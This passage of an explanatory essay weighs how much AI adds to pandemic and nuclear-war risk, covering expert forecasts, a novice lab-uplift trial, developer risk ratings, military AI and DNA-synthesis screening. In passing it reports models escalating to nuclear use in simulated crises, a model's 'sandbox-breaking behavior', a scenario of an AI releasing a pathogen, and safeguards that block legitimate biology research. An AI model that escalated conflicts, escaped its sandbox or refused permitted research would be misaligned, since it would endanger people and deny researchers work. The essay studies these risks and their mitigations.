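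### How much AI adds to biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how their answer would change if AI had certain abilities. The median expert's answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

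| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

A constant risk of 0.3% a year would add up to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% a year to about 14%. The safeguards would remove roughly nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. They include protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules) and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. They also require the leading models to stay closed, which conflicts with LeCun's case for open ones.

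Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk should then have been about 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, their median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. This second group may have disagreed with the first, or people may have decided that the test was a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

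A global catastrophe would have to kill about 8,000 times as many people as an epidemic that killed 100,000. AI might make such an epidemic five times as likely without raising the risk of a global catastrophe by the same factor, especially if it mainly helped beginners copy known diseases.

### The trial with 153 novices

A written test can't show whether a beginner could do the work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks,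 compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The result surprised the forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs.

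This was a small change, and the trial doesn't justify a large one. Only nine people succeeded, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the result, as Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but not against a moderate one.

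The models are also out of date. An analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they may still be poor at teaching manual skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The design made the work easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they let participants do the steps separately. But a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and might already be a trained biologist, whom AI could help in different ways.

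AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them. On the virologists' troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28% and recent models alone 55–61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices were evidently not using the models' full abilities, so AI could become more useful to them as it does more of the work itself.

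Even so, the forecasters in Parry's survey expected only 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They would put the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if a repeat found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it.

### The developers' own assessments

Developers now rate their models as more dangerous than the trial alone would suggest. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced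 attackers.

In November the company again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, was below the threshold for new weapons. In one exercise for that assessment, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, but no team's plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability, which is below "Critical".

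These ratings don't contradict the trial. The rated models are newer than those in the trial, and developers add safeguards when they can no longer rule out a danger, which requires less evidence than showing the danger exists. But the companies are assessing their own products. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.1, calls for new tests by third parties and independent assessments of the risk.

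Few people want to cause an epidemic, and that may limit the danger more than any lack of skill does. Successful biological attacks are extremely rare. David Manheim, who studies such risks, told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "They're busy." In the same article, Amodei is quoted as worrying that AI could give the skill to those who do want to. Suppose 1,000 people would release a deadly pathogen if they could, but only one knows how. If AI taught 1% of the others, about 11 people would be both willing and able to do it.

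### AI in war and nuclear decisions

AI could make wars more likely or deadlier. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examine each target independently. If the officers were right, a person approved every strike but had little control over whom it killed. Better identification could spare civilians, but finding targets faster also lets an army attack more of them.

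In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts the operator's radio link. Leaders may be more willing to attack when they can send machines instead of soldiers. But a country also has less reason to retaliate when it loses a machine instead of soldiers. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a strike that he said would have killed about 150 people, because he thought it disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That drone had remote operators, but the same reasoning would apply to one that flew itself.

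Several researchers have tested language models in simulated crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in a few cases they launched nuclear weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated nuclear crises between newer models, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. We can't use these results to estimate the probability of a real war, because a model may treat such a game as fiction and the rules affect how it plays. But they are a good reason not to rely on such a model for advice in a crisis.

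No nuclear power is known to let AI decide whether to launch. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a person can still make that decision because of a machine's mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. AI could prevent such errors by comparing data from more sensors, but it could also produce convincing errors of its own and leave an officer less time to question them.

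AI might also increase the risk of nuclear war without taking part in the decision to launch. In a 2018 RAND report, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn considered what would happen if AI became good at finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, which countries hide so that they can retaliate after an attack. A government that feared losing its weapons, even mistakenly, might put them on higher alert or fire them early.

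Nobody has measured the combined effect of these possibilities, so the evidence does not show whether AI has raised or lowered the chance of a large war. Forecasts of nuclear war may already include some risk from AI, and a war that began with an AI's false alarm would count under both AI risk and war.

### AI as a protection

LeCun argues that misuse can be countered because defenders will have better AI than attackers. He and others also count AI's medical benefits in its favour. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

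AI can help design vaccines, but faster design would have saved little time during the COVID-19 pandemic. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after the company had tested it on thousands of people and begun to manufacture it. AI could do more by shortening trials and production, or by finding one vaccine that works against many related viruses before any of them causes a pandemic.

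Outbreak detection could improve. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. But a warning is useful only if someone acts on it. BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses AI to scan news reports, alerted its clients to unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, yet the pandemic still happened.

Safeguards against misuse can also slow protective research. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the public version of its newest model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. In early testing it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing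 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company has to judge who is asking as well as what they ask, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may want similar help.

In the invented example, these benefits would reduce AI's net contribution to the total risk. Suppose the 3% risk from pandemics that don't need AI would have been 4% without AI. The total risk would then be 4% without AI and 8% with it, so AI would have added 4 points instead of 5. AI would have to prevent 2 points of other pandemic risk to offset the pandemics it makes possible, and 5 points of other risk overall to leave the total unchanged. Nobody can measure those amounts yet, but anyone who counts AI-assisted pandemics against AI should also count the pandemics it prevents in its favour.

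### Measures that suit every ranking

A measure that stopped half of the AI-assisted pandemics in the example would reduce the total risk from 8% to 7% in every row of the table. People can therefore agree on some precautions without agreeing about which danger ranks first.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of these. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes their letter, which described this as "a rare moment of agreement". Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype can also support screening, because people could misuse synthetic DNA long before chatbots existed.

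On 5 November, the American government adopted a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders and verify customers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover privately funded buyers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Bills in both houses of Congress could close that gap.

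American law also can't bind every foreign supplier. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* recommends putting screening on the agenda for talks between the two governments. Screening would be easier to verify than most promises about AI, and would place little burden on AI developers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep American customers.

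Screening can't stop natural epidemics, and it won't stop every deliberate one. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, considers it only one of many tools. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made. Those preparations would also help if an AI released a pathogen on its own, as in *AI 2027*, though they might not be enough against an adversary that could adapt.

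Governments could keep people in charge of nuclear launch decisions and give them more time to check a warning. That would reduce the danger from both faulty satellites and faulty AI. Some strategists would object that a country that waits too long may lose its weapons before it can respond, so the extra time is safest for countries whose weapons can survive a first strike.

Independent tests of what AI models can do would also be useful whichever danger is ranked highest. Testers can check whether a model might help someone make a weapon, which concerns people who fear disease most, and look for signs that it would act against its users. Pinker and Etzioni already support outside oversight of AI companies, although neither thinks AI is the greatest danger.

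The ranking matters more for measures that would give up some of AI's benefits, such as Ord's proposed moratorium on superintelligence. In the example, even perfect screening would not reduce the 3% risk from AI alone. Someone who put that risk at 0.1% might reasonably stop at screening and vaccines. At 10%, they would have a strong reason to want the moratorium as well, even if it delayed some cures.
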